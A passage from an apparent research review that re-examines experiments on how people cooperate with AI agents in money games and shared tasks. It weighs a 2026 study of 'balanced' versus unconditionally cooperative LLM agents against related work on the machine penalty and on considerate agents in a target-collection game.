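In the labelled version, participants must have cooperated in 39% to 50% of rounds with the balanced agent and in 26% to 37% with the cooperative agent. With the balanced agent, 87.5% of rounds ended in an agreement and participants kept 43.2% of those agreements, so they cooperated in at least 37.8% of all rounds. If they had also cooperated in every round without an agreement, the rate would be 50.3%. The same calculation for the cooperative agent gives 25.8% to 44.7%. The two rates must also be 13.1 points apart, which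 narrows both ranges to those given above.

The balanced agent's own cooperation rate follows in the same way, and the formulas from the last section turn the rates into payoffs:

| Estimates per round, labelled versions | Cooperative agent | Balanced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human cooperation | 26–37% | 39–50% |
| Agent cooperation | about 100% | 79–92% |
| Joint payoff | 103–109 | 104–113 |
| Human's payoff | 76–77 | 65–72 |
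| Human's lead over the agent | 44–52 | 20–37 |

These ranges include every value consistent with the published averages. They don't account for sampling error, and they depend on the agent being unable to tell which people were about to defect. If it could tell, the payoffs with the balanced agent would be higher, by at most about two points for the human and four for the pair.

Even so, the human clearly earned less with the balanced agent, by roughly 5 to 12 points a round, or 3 to 7 yuan over the ten rounds. The human's lead over the agent was also 15 to 24 points smaller, so the gains were more even, as claim (b) predicts. The labelled versions thus match the invented example in the last section, in which balance leaves the person with less but doesn't reduce the pair's total.

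The benefit to the pair is much less certain. On these estimates, the joint payoff was between zero and four points higher with the balanced agent. To make up for its own defections, that agent had to draw somewhere between 4 and 12 points more cooperation from its partners than the cooperative agent did. The measured difference was 13.1 points, just above that range, but its confidence interval starts at 3.8, just below it.

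Nobody received the agents' points, so only the human's payoff was worth real money. Participants paired with the cooperative agent earned more than those paired with the balanced one, and no person or organisation lost money as a result. Judged by its effect on real people, the cooperative agent was the better partner in this experiment.

### Possible reasons for the difference

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion predicts the opposite result, unless people thought the cooperative agent's losses mattered less than the balanced agent's. The questionnaires offer little support for that explanation. Participants saw no significant difference in the two agents' capacity to feel, and they rated the cooperative agent higher on capacity to act and take responsibility.

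Self-interest doesn't explain the result either, because participants earned more by defecting after an agreement (at least 73 points on average) than by cooperating (at most 70). Participants broke 56.8% of their agreements with the balanced agent, while the agent broke only 9.6%. Even if the agent defected only when the participant did too, that happened in at most 17% of the cases where a participant broke an agreement. In the rest, the participant collected the full 80 points.

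#### Strong reciprocity and norms

Wang and colleagues suggest that the balanced agent brought out people's strong reciprocity. Of the three agents, it was the closest to a strong reciprocator, so it may have seemed more like a person and led people to treat it by the norms they apply to one another.

The main evidence comes from a question asked after the last round. Participants guessed how often the others in their version of the experiment had cooperated, and a correct guess earned 10 yuan. Those who had met the balanced agent guessed 53.6% on average, the highest of any group. Among those who had met the cooperative agent, some expected others to return its generosity and some expected them to exploit it. Participants' guesses also predicted their own cooperation better than any of their ratings of the partner did. Once the analysis accounted for the guesses and ratings, the difference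 between the balanced and cooperative agents disappeared.

That is what one would expect if the balanced agent had created a norm of cooperation that people followed, or if people simply guessed that others had behaved as they had. Participants who played against machines never saw another participant's choice, so they had little to go on except their own behaviour and the agents'. The guesses were also inaccurate. People with the balanced agent guessed 53.6% when the true rate was at most about 50%, and people with human partners, who had watched ten other participants choose, guessed 37.2% when the true rate was at least 41%. Asking for the guess before the first round and again after each round would show whether the belief or the cooperation came first.

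Another difficulty with strong reciprocity as an explanation is that the agent's readiness to withdraw cooperation could influence people only if they noticed it, and they had few chances to. On average, participants reached about nine agreements with the balanced agent and saw it break fewer than one. Most people who cheated it got away with it. Perhaps its messages conveyed that it would not tolerate cheating, but in that case the messages influenced people more than its choices did.

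Wang and colleagues call their findings on mechanism correlational and acknowledge that the design can't separate strong reciprocity from self-interested reciprocity. In the first version of the article, they advised manufacturers against building machines whose sole focus is to assist people. The evidence better supports the more careful wording of the later version.

#### Broken promises

Wang and colleagues claim that occasional broken promises are associated with more human cooperation. For the 432 participants who played against labelled agents, they fitted a curve relating how often the agents broke their promises to a participant to how often that participant cooperated. On the fitted curve, people cooperate in about 32% of rounds with agents that never break a promise. Cooperation peaks at about 37%, only five or six percentage points higher, when agents break roughly one promise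 in six, and drops below 20% when they break most of them.

The curve also pools all three personas. Everyone who met the cooperative agent is at zero, because that agent kept all its promises. People slightly above zero mostly met the balanced agent, and those further above zero met the selfish one. The curve therefore largely reflects the differences between the personas, and anything else that set the balanced agent apart would produce the same shape.

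Comparing people within the balanced agent's group would be more informative. If its broken promises were spread at random, about four in ten of the people who played with it never saw one. For them, the agent kept its word just as the cooperative agent did. If they cooperated as much as the rest of the group, the broken promises can't have raised cooperation. Wang and colleagues have posted their data, so others could check this. A new experiment could go further by having agents with identical personas break promises at random, at rates the experimenters set.

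Human experts also read the step-by-step reasoning that the balanced agent produced before it broke an agreement. They judged that it mostly defected to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, and seldom to exploit a partner it expected to cooperate. These motives fit the persona, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its choice.

#### Messages and apparent intelligence

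The personas also affected what the agents wrote. Participants rated the cooperative agent's messages higher than the balanced agent's on all seven qualities in the questionnaire, including clarity and courtesy. Yet the balanced agent reached agreements more often (87.5% of rounds against 81.1%), and people were more likely to keep them. Better writing therefore can't explain the balanced agent's advantage, but the content of its messages might. People could be more likely to keep an agreement after an appeal to a fair deal than after an offer of help, even if both agents then made the same choices.

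The experimenters could have separated the effect of the messages from the effect of the choices by letting one persona write the messages and another make the choices. Every participant also played ten rounds without any messages, half of them before the rounds with messages and half after. In those rounds, a persona could influence people only through its choices. Wang and colleagues mention these rounds in the supplement but don't report the results, which would help test the article's explanation. If the balanced agent drew more cooperation there as well, its choices would look like the cause; otherwise, the messages would be the more likely explanation.

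Another possibility is that people exploit a partner who doesn't seem to understand the game. People rated the cooperative agent the least intelligent, and among those who played against labelled agents, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation better than any other rating of the partner. Perceived trustworthiness predicted cooperation between people, but not with machines. This explanation seems at least as plausible as strong reciprocity, and a designer could respond to it differently, by having the agent say it has noticed a defection but keep cooperating. However, how often agents broke promises was only very weakly correlated with how intelligent people thought they were (0.11), so broken promises are probably not the main reason the balanced agent seemed more intelligent.

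### The unlabelled versions

The nearest thing to a replication is the second half of the same experiment, in which participants didn't know for certain whether their partners were people or machines. Wang and colleagues describe the key results as unchanged. For the comparison between the balanced agent and human partners, this is right: d was −0.07, and the difference wasn't significant. The cooperative agent's disadvantage almost disappeared, though:

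| Balanced agent compared with cooperative agent | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in human cooperation | 13.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Confidence interval | 3.8 to 22.3 | −5.6 to 13.8 |
| Agreements people broke (balanced, cooperative) | 56.8%, 68.2% | 63.0%, 66.5% |
| Difference in guesses at others' cooperation | significant | not significant (p = 0.47) |

The difference in broken agreements, 63.0% against 66.5%, is also not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The cooperative agent's shortfall relative to human partners was small (d = −0.19). It was significant in one of the two tests that Wang and colleagues report, but not in the other, which corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

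The experiment's central contrast, between an agent that weighs its own interest and one that simply helps, is therefore clear only in the labelled versions. In the unlabelled versions, the estimated joint payoff, using the same method as above, is one to three points lower with the balanced agent than with the cooperative one, because the small gain in human cooperation no longer makes up for the agent's own defections. By the same estimates, the human again earns less with the balanced agent, though only slightly.

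It isn't obvious why the label should matter so much. The "machine" label may have made people readier to exploit the cooperative agent. But when asked afterwards, participants in the unlabelled versions tended to say they didn't think their partners were human. Chance and differences between the people who took part may also account for some of the change.

### Different cities

In both halves of the experiment, comparing the balanced agent with the cooperative one also means comparing students in two cities. In the labelled half, students in Xi'an played the balanced agent in March, while students in Kunming played the other two agents and one another in April and May. In the unlabelled half, students in Xi'an played the balanced agent and one another, and students in Taiyuan played the cooperative and selfish agents.

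One of the two labelled sessions with the balanced agent, which supplied half of the data behind the experiment's best-known result, had participants who were older on average and a higher share of women than any other session. Its 72 participants had an average age of 25, and 78% were women. In the other 15 sessions, the average age was between about 19 and 22, and between 29% and 64% of participants were women.

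Students in Xi'an showed no sign of being more cooperative than students in Kunming. When they played one another in the unlabelled half, they broke 54.5% of their agreements, while students in Kunming who played one another in the labelled half broke 45.2%. This suggests that location didn't create the balanced agent's advantage, but the evidence is weak because the labelling differed too. Participants also completed a standard measure of social value orientation, the weight that a person puts on someone else's payoff relative to their own, but the published regressions leave it out. Adjusting for it would help to test whether differences between the students explain the advantage. A better test would be to repeat the experiment and randomly assign people to agents within each session.

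### How far the result carries

Changing partners every round is a sensible way to study social preferences, but it removes most of what makes a team. Participants had no history with their partner, expected no future with it, and had nothing to produce together. The cooperative agent couldn't earn loyalty by helping someone repeatedly. Direct reciprocity should favour the balanced agent more strongly in longer relationships, but this experiment didn't test that.

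The partners were less new than they appeared, because all the agents in a version were copies of one model with one prompt. A participant could therefore learn within a few rounds how "the machines" behaved. Someone who had seen the cooperative agent cooperate five times could be nearly certain that it would cooperate a sixth time. Cooperation rates for each round would show whether people treated the agents differently from the start, which would point to the messages as the cause, or only after some experience, which would point to the agents' choices.

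The sample also limits the result. Nearly all the participants were Chinese students, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about applying it to other cultures and populations. The machine penalty seems to differ between Japan and the United States, so people elsewhere might treat these agents quite differently.

The same prompt may also produce a different agent today. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah told models to divide resources fairly, and several newer models tended to raise collective welfare rather than share benefits equally. A model like that could act more like the cooperative agent when given a "fair-minded" persona, although the persona here also tells the model to put itself first. Models that reason at length before they answer may instead cooperate less than the original balanced agent. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed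 in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found that such models consistently cooperated less in cooperation games than models without explicit reasoning. A developer who copied the balanced persona into a current model would need to measure how often it cooperates before expecting people to respond as these students did.

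## Other money games between people and machines

The 2026 experiment is a single study. If people take advantage of a machine because it always helps, they should also do so in other games played for money. But most studies of these games compare a machine with a person, so they don't show whether people would cooperate more with a less helpful machine.

### Taking advantage of a machine that cooperates

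*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Each person played one game once, without messages, and knew whether the partner was a person or an AI. A point was usually worth 2 cents. The experiments tested whether the machine penalty arises because people expect machines to be selfish, or because they expect machines to cooperate but are more willing to exploit a machine than a person.

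The trust game separates these explanations best. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then split the points evenly, 70 each, or take 100 and leave her partner with nothing. By then she knows that her partner has cooperated, so mistrust can't be her reason for taking the 100. The share of second players who split the points evenly was 75% when the partner was a person and 34% when it was a machine.

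| Game and role | Does defecting on a cooperator pay? | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | No | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | Yes | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | Yes | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
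| Stag hunt | No | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from machines as from people. They cooperated significantly less with machines only in games where they could earn more by defecting on a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, a player could finish ahead of a cooperative partner by giving up some of her own points, but few did, so it is unlikely that people mainly wanted to beat the machine.

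Of the three games with a gap, the trust game has the strongest evidence. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only lower cooperation with machines. On two-sided tests, the differences in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken would just miss the usual 5% threshold, while the difference in the trust game would still easily meet it. The trust result also held when they repeated the game a year later with 422 new participants and different descriptions of the AI.

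Another game, with 326 participants, tested how people respond to kindness. The second player could take a risk for the first player's sake, with nothing extra to gain. The first player could then split the money evenly or keep all of it. Of the first players who reached this point, 43% split evenly with a person and 22% with a machine. Those who kept everything also felt less guilty if their partner was a machine.

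#### Whether the machine's helpfulness was the cause

These results show that people exploit a cooperative machine more than a cooperative person. They don't test claim (a), because the experiments didn't vary how cooperative the machine was. In each game, the AI cooperated as often as human players had, so in the prisoner's dilemma it defected about half the time. The instructions described the AI as developed to care about outcomes in a way similar to people.

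The published counts allow a rough comparison of participants by what they expected from the machine. In the prisoner's dilemma, 28 of the 52 people who expected the machine to cooperate did so themselves (54%), compared with 8 of the 49 who expected it to defect (16%). If people mainly exploited machines they expected to be helpful, the first group should have cooperated less than the second.

The comparison can't establish cause, because people who intend to cooperate may assume that their partner will too. But it suggests that a machine will do badly if people expect it to defect.

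Karpus and colleagues warn that people could exploit AI more if industry and lawmakers announce that it will be benevolent by default. That goes beyond their evidence, since nobody in the experiments heard such an announcement. Their explanation for why people exploit AI is more useful for thinking about balanced agents. People may cooperate with one another because each recognises that the other is giving something up. A machine that cooperates because someone programmed it to doesn't appear to be giving anything up, so people may feel no need to give something up in return.

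If that is right, an agent with visible interests of its own might earn more cooperation, provided people believe the interests are real. But people could see the balanced agent's interests as programming, and then it would have no advantage. No experiment here tests which is true.

### Japan and the United States

Karpus later took the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma to Japan with a partly different team. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares the Japanese results with the earlier American ones. Cooperating cost a player the same in both games: 30 points, whatever the partner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a player had to guess what her partner would do, while the second player in the trust game already knew that it had cooperated. Setting the games side by side therefore gives a rough idea of what known cooperation earns in return:

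| Share who cooperated | US, human partner | US, machine | Japan, human partner | Japan, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (partner's choice unknown) | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Trust game (partner has already cooperated) | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |

Americans cooperated much more with a person who had already cooperated than with one whose choice they didn't know, but knowing that a machine had already cooperated made no difference. In Japan, people cooperated more in the trust game with both kinds of partner, although the increase with machines was small enough that it could be chance.

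The comparison is between two games with different participants, and the first player in the trust game does her partner a more obvious favour. But it gives some support to a weaker version of the exploitation claim. In the American sample, people neither punished nor rewarded a machine for being helpful, which is discouraging for a designer who hopes that steady generosity will make users generous.

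Feelings about exploitation followed the same pattern. After the result, participants rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Among those who had defected on a cooperative partner, the averages in the United States were 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was a machine. In Japan, the average was 2.5 for exploiting a machine and similar for exploiting a person. The Japanese exploiters were also angrier and more disappointed than the American ones, but they still rated their happiness at 5.1 out of 6.

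The guilt result may explain the difference in behaviour, but the study can't show that it does, because people answered after they had chosen and the analysis covers only those who exploited their partner. The study also offers two speculative explanations. People in Japan may be readier to believe that robots have feelings, or they may think more about a person who would lose out if the machine did. Giving the agent emotional language might help if the first explanation is right, and naming the person it works for might help if the second is.

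The finding that Japan has no machine penalty is also uncertain. Among people who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% in Japan cooperated with a machine and 69% with a person. That difference isn't statistically significant, but a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though this is clear only in the trust game.

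The American data came from early 2019 and the Japanese data from mid-2021, so the pandemic began between the two. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the difference, because Americans were still exploiting machines in the trust game in 2020.

Some people would exploit machines even without a machine penalty. In Japan, 44% of second players took the 100 points from a machine that had just trusted them, and about a third did the same to a person. Some users in either country would therefore exploit an unconditional helper.

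### Who receives the machine's earnings

An office agent's losses often fall on whoever it works for, but participants in most laboratory games don't know whether anyone bears the machine's losses. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 gave no information about what happened to the machine's money, and only nine paid it to a person.

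They then tested whether this matters with 1,198 participants in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest only received money. In some groups, people played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. In others, the partner first made a kind or unkind move, and the participant then chose the division. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two divisions, one of which paid them more, and received the payoff from one choice picked at random.

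| Partner, and who received its earnings | Chose the more generous division |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine, with earnings going to an uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| A machine, with earnings going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information | 14.5% |
| A machine that "keeps" its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine, with earnings going to nobody | 9.4% |

People were much more generous to the machine when a human benefited, though less so than to a person directly. It didn't matter whether that human had programmed the machine or was just another participant.

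People who weren't told where the machine's earnings went behaved much like those who knew that no person would gain. When asked afterwards, 42% of them thought that nobody received the money, compared with only 18% of a separate group who read the same instructions but didn't play. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form convenient beliefs about machines' earnings, because it is easier to take money that would otherwise go to nobody. A designer who wants people to consider an agent's principal should probably say who that is.

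#### What this means for inequity aversion

The study also estimated β, the weight people give to being ahead, which was missing from the earlier discussion of Fehr and Schmidt's model. It averaged 0.35 with a human partner, about 0.25 with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and close to zero with the other machines.

By the earlier calculation, people need a β of at least about 0.14 to cooperate with the cooperative agent and about 0.20 to cooperate with the balanced one. Someone with the average β would therefore cooperate with either agent if a person received the agent's points, but with neither if nobody received them.

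These predictions are rough, because people differ widely from the average and the estimates come from other games. They are also clearly too low for the 2026 experiment, where participants cooperated in between a quarter and half of the rounds even though nobody received the agents' points. Talking to the agents may have added a motive that choices about dividing money don't measure.

The estimates are also a problem for the strong-reciprocity explanation. People rewarded kind moves by a person or by a machine whose earnings went to a person, but not by a machine when no person gained from its earnings or when they had no information. The balanced agent's points in 2026 also went to nobody, so it is harder to see why people would reciprocate with it. Again, conversation could be the reason, but then the result would depend on how the agent talks as well as on how it weighs its own interest.

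#### An apparent contradiction

A prisoner's dilemma experiment from Universitat Jaume I in Spain seems to show that a human beneficiary makes no difference. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, compared human partners with an artificial agent that behaved like a human and acted on a human's behalf. People cooperated equally with both when the game was played once. When it was repeated a fixed number of times, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

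So a beneficiary doesn't always protect a machine from exploitation. But the experiment compares only two kinds of partner, humans and an agent that acts for a person. Without a third group whose agent acts for nobody, it can't show whether the beneficiary helped. People might have exploited the agent even more if it had no beneficiary.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Von Schenk and colleagues found that a beneficiary narrows the gap between how people treat a machine and how they treat a person, but that people still treated the machine worse. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also show that a gap can remain.

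The lack of a gap in the one-shot games fits the idea that a beneficiary helps, since the American participants in *Algorithm exploitation* cooperated less with a machine in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to put much weight on this comparison. For example, one was in a laboratory in Spain and the other was online in the United States.

Other evidence also suggests that having a person behind the machine only partly protects against worse treatment. In one of Karpus and colleagues' repeat experiments, people still exploited the AI in the trust game when its earnings went to an institution it represented. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people also treated partners worse when they knew an AI was making the partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they weren't sure whether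 an AI was involved.

If people already exploit an agent less when they know whom it represents, a balanced agent's firmness adds less protection. But the points it protects then belong to somebody, so there is more reason to protect them. In the 2026 study, people had little reason to spare the cooperative agent, so the result may overstate the difference between the agents when a colleague's budget is at stake.

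### Repeated games and the chance to talk

Teammates usually meet again, so an agent can respond to how people treat it. Crandall and colleagues' *Cooperating with machines* (2018) used reciprocating agents, which were learning algorithms that reacted to their partner's moves and could also send ready-made messages. Anwar and Georgalos report that the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, so that a person and a machine cooperated as much as two people did. This was early evidence that a reciprocating agent can work well if it also signals what it is doing.

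However, as Karpus and colleagues point out, the algorithms succeeded when people believed they might be playing with another person. In a follow-up experiment in 2019, cooperation fell sharply once people knew that their partner was a machine. Von Schenk and colleagues add that participants in these experiments didn't know what happened to the machine's earnings, so people who knew they were playing with a machine may have assumed that nobody would lose money if they didn't cooperate.

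#### One conversation was enough

Anwar and Georgalos let people talk freely with a chatbot they knew was an AI. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with the chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or with another person. Each player got 30 points a round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. Everyone played seven games. After each round there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

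| Partner and communication | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before the first round of each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | about 77% |

With the AI, a single conversation raised cooperation nearly as much as chatting before every round. In an earlier experiment between people with the same payoffs, chatting before every round raised cooperation further. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that the extra conversations added little with the AI because cooperation seldom needed repair. The AI opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

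The AI's play most resembled tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. It was therefore closer to a balanced agent than to an unconditional helper, without needing a self-interested persona. Against tit-for-tat, a person could expect 150 points per game if she always cooperated and 105 if she always defected. If the AI had cooperated unconditionally, she could have expected 185 points from defecting.

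Participants who couldn't talk to the AI had much the same incentive to cooperate, yet they cooperated in only 49% of rounds. So an agent's readiness to withdraw cooperation does little to increase cooperation unless people know about it or have some other way to settle on cooperating. A balanced agent should probably explain its conditions for cooperating at the start.

People almost always kept their commitments to cooperate in this experiment, even though breaking them offered a relatively larger gain than in the 2026 experiment (7 points on top of 30, compared with 10 on top of 70). In the 2026 experiment, people met a new partner every round and broke more than half of their agreements with the balanced agent. The prospect of further rounds with the same partner most likely explains the difference, though the participants and the AI model also differed.

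People were less consistent about threats. When they had threatened to punish defection and their partner defected, they followed through only about half the time. The AI punished for longer than people did, which could be a problem in a real team, where someone might miss one deadline by accident and face several rounds of retaliation.

#### What the comparison leaves open

When players chatted before every round, they cooperated about eight points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three games. This is good evidence that a machine penalty isn't inevitable, even when people know they are playing with a machine.

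The experiment is weaker evidence that conversation removed a penalty. It had no pairs of people who played without chat, so there may have been no penalty to remove. It also can't show whether an unconditional helper would have done worse, because every AI in it behaved in much the same way.

With chat before every round, the most common strategy depended on the partner. With a person, it was tit-for-tat (40% of participants). With the AI, it was unconditional cooperation (also 40%, compared with 15% with a person), which is almost the opposite of exploitation. But these estimates are fragile because so few games included a defection, and the two strategies look identical when both sides cooperate throughout.

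In an earlier version of the study, released in March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos concluded that conditional rules, rather than the trust that people develop with one another, sustained cooperation with the AI. The October revision instead reports that people acted more conditionally with humans than with the AI, and it no longer reports fewer social messages in conversations with the AI. The evidence for high cooperation rates is much stronger than the evidence for either account of the strategies behind them.

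The Spanish experiment did find a gap in repeated play. One difference is that its games had a fixed number of rounds, and people who feel little guilt about exploiting a machine could be especially likely to do so in the last few. An assistant used for a single project has the same problem in its final week.

### Games that vary the machine's behaviour

A few experiments compare machines that behave differently. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) used a prisoner's dilemma in which partners could propose cooperation and commit to it. About 60% to 80% of participants cooperated when their partner kept its commitments, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Participants cooperated more with cooperative AI partners than with uncooperative ones.

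This result fits the 2026 experiment, in which people also cooperated more with the cooperative agent than with the selfish one. It isn't evidence against claim (a), because the disputed comparison is between an agent that always helps and one that usually helps but looks after itself, and an uncooperative machine isn't an example of the second.

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) compared how people played against two kinds of learning algorithm in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. One mimicked human players, and the other maximised its own profit. How much people cooperated depended on which algorithm they faced and on its strategy. Against the profit-maximiser, their cooperation also more closely followed a theoretical threshold that predicts when cooperating should be worthwhile. People may calculate more when they know that the other side is calculating. Neither algorithm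 was an unconditional helper, so this study also lacks the comparison that matters for this report.

#### The same behaviour hidden in a group

The public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues makes the right kind of comparison, between a program that always gave everything and one that matched the group. The 236 participants stayed in the same groups for all ten rounds.

Mutzner and colleagues found small or negligible differences between the programs' effects on cooperation, though they had expected the fully generous program to strengthen it and the free-rider to weaken it. People's contributions depended mainly on what the group had given in the previous round and on their own earlier contributions. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma played afterwards also showed no lasting effect of the program's rule.

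A statistical test for equivalence ruled out an effect of the AI label larger than 5 of the 100 tokens each player could contribute. The evidence on the program's behaviour is less precise because the experiment had only about 80 groups, roughly 26 for each rule, and players in the same group influenced one another. The experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the generous program and the matching one.

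There are also good reasons to expect little effect from either program. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had been generous, and they didn't know the program's rule. The matching program also barely changed anyone's incentives. If a player gave one more token, the program gave a quarter of a token more in the next round, which returned less than a tenth of a token to her, so she still lost by contributing.

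This result is most relevant to teams where nobody can see who did what. If colleagues can't see what an AI contributes to a shared document, it may neither encourage them nor tempt them to do less, and making it balanced would gain little. If they can see its work and leave specific tasks to it, the two-player games are probably a better guide.

None of these experiments compares an unconditional helper with a balanced agent among the same kind of participants while identifying both as machines and making their behaviour visible. The support for claim (a) therefore still rests on the labelled half of the 2026 experiment. The wider literature makes it plausible that people exploit a helpful machine, at least among Americans in one-off games, but it doesn't show that balance solves the problem. There is also evidence for naming the person behind the machine and for letting people talk to the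 machine before they start, neither of which requires the agent to withhold help.

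## Experiments in which people and AI share a task

In the money games, a generous partner never used up a person's chance to cooperate. But the amount of work in a shared task is often limited, and once an AI has written a section of a report, the person can no longer write it. A fast AI teammate can therefore leave its partner with little to do, even when neither is taking advantage of the other.

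Most experiments on shared tasks use simple video games in which both players share one score. A person gains nothing by exploiting her partner in a common-interest task, so these experiments can't test claim (a), that people cooperate less with a more cooperative agent. But they can show how an agent's behaviour affects the division of work (claim (b)) and the team's output (claim (c)).

### Five agents that collect targets

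Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration*, designed a game in which a person and an AI collect moving targets in a circular arena. Each target is worth 0 to 15 points and disappears when either player catches it or it leaves the arena. The person clicks on a target, and the software steers her marker to intercept it. Players aim for the highest team score, though the screen also shows how much each has collected. Cross-hairs mark the target each player is chasing.

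The five AI agents used the same planning program, which considers every sequence of up to three catches and picks the most valuable. They differed in how they took account of the person:

- **Ignorant** has no information about which target the person is chasing, so it may go for the same one.
- **Omit** leaves out any target that the person is chasing or will catch on her way.
- **Divide** works like Omit but also stays in the half of the arena away from the person.
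- **Delay** works like Omit but pauses before each new target for about as long as the person does.
- **Bottom-Feeder** works like Omit but goes for the least valuable targets.

The 287 participants, all in the United States, each received a flat $5. They played a three-minute round with each of two agents, then rated both and chose the one they preferred to play with. They did this once with at most five targets in the arena and once with at most fifteen. The agents changed colour in between, so few participants would have realised they were playing with the same two agents.

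#### Scores

Ignorant collected more points than any other agent, and people collected the fewest when they played with it. With five targets, people scored higher with each of the other four agents than with Ignorant, and highest with Delay. With fifteen targets, they scored highest with Bottom-Feeder, but which agent they played with mattered less because there was usually another target to catch.

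The team's total score changed much less than the split. With fifteen targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher on average than teams with Ignorant. With five targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest and teams with Omit were close behind.

Suppose a 12-point target and a 5-point target are crossing the arena, and the person is heading for the 12-point one. Omit leaves it to her and takes the other. Ignorant may take the 12-point target, and she then has to turn round for the 5-point one. If she catches it, the team scores 17 points, the same as with Omit. If she has lost too much time to reach it, the team scores 5 points fewer than with Omit. But if she was never going to reach the 12-point target in time, the team loses those 12 points with Omit. Whether giving way helps the team therefore depends on how good the person is and how much else there is to do.

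Mayer and colleagues conclude that teams with Omit did as well as teams with Ignorant, and sometimes better, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Their Bayes factors compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. A value above 3 counts as evidence for a difference, and a value below one third as evidence against one. With fifteen targets, the value for Omit against Ignorant was between 0.4 and 1, so the experiment shows neither that Omit improved the team's score nor that the two agents were equally good. It does suggest that an agent can be much more considerate without an obvious loss of output.

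#### Preferences

People disliked Ignorant. The preprint of the study, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Collaboration*, gives the share of pairings in which people chose each agent:

| Agent | Chosen, at most 5 targets | Chosen, at most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

One participant wrote that Omit "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

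The result for Bottom-Feeder suggests that an agent can leave too much to its human teammate. When targets were scarce, people liked having the valuable ones to themselves, and 56% of those who played with both Bottom-Feeder and Omit preferred Bottom-Feeder. When targets were plentiful, Bottom-Feeder chased nearly worthless ones while better ones left the arena. Only 16% preferred it to Omit in that condition, and people rated it as less competent than any other agent.

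To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the differences between the two agents that each person had met. People tended to choose the agent with the smaller gap between its score and their own, but neither score by itself had a clear effect. With five targets, they also avoided agents that had "stolen" targets they were already chasing, and the evidence for this was far stronger than for the effect of the score gap.

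The five agents differed in several ways at once, so the model can't fully separate a dislike of uneven scores from other dislikes, such as feeling crowded. Scores, steals and crossed paths together predicted only 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Questionnaire ratings predicted 81% to 84%, but some of them measured how fun or easy the agent was to play with, which is close to measuring which agent people preferred.

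People also seemed to mind falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion assumes the same asymmetry for money. The evidence here is a chart of the average scores with each agent, because the statistical model included the size of the gap but not who was ahead. This is a reasonable reading of the chart, but nobody has tested it directly.

#### Adding a bonus

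With a flat payment, people had little reason to care about the team's score. Mayer and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with 93 new participants, who earned a $2 bonus if their team finished in the top half. People chose Omit in 74% of pairings, up from 64%, and Divide in 42%, down from 59%. Ignorant rose from 22% to 31%, but people still usually avoided it.

Mayer and colleagues suggest that the bonus nudged people towards agents that were both considerate and productive. That may be right, but the two groups also differed in age, with the second about eight years older on average. The second group was also small. If Mayer and colleagues assigned the pairs of agents evenly, each agent was an option in only about 75 choices, and a ten-point rise for Omit could plausibly be chance. They report a Bayes factor above 100 for this rise, which is hard to reconcile with so few choices.

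Choosing a less productive agent also couldn't reduce anyone's bonus, because everyone played four rounds with the agents they were given. If people had to play for money with the agent they chose, more of them might choose Ignorant.

### An even split without self-interest

Contributions are more even with Omit than with Ignorant, although Omit has no interest of its own to protect. It doesn't track who has done more, and it never withholds help from someone who does too little. If the person stopped clicking, Omit would go for every target it could reach.

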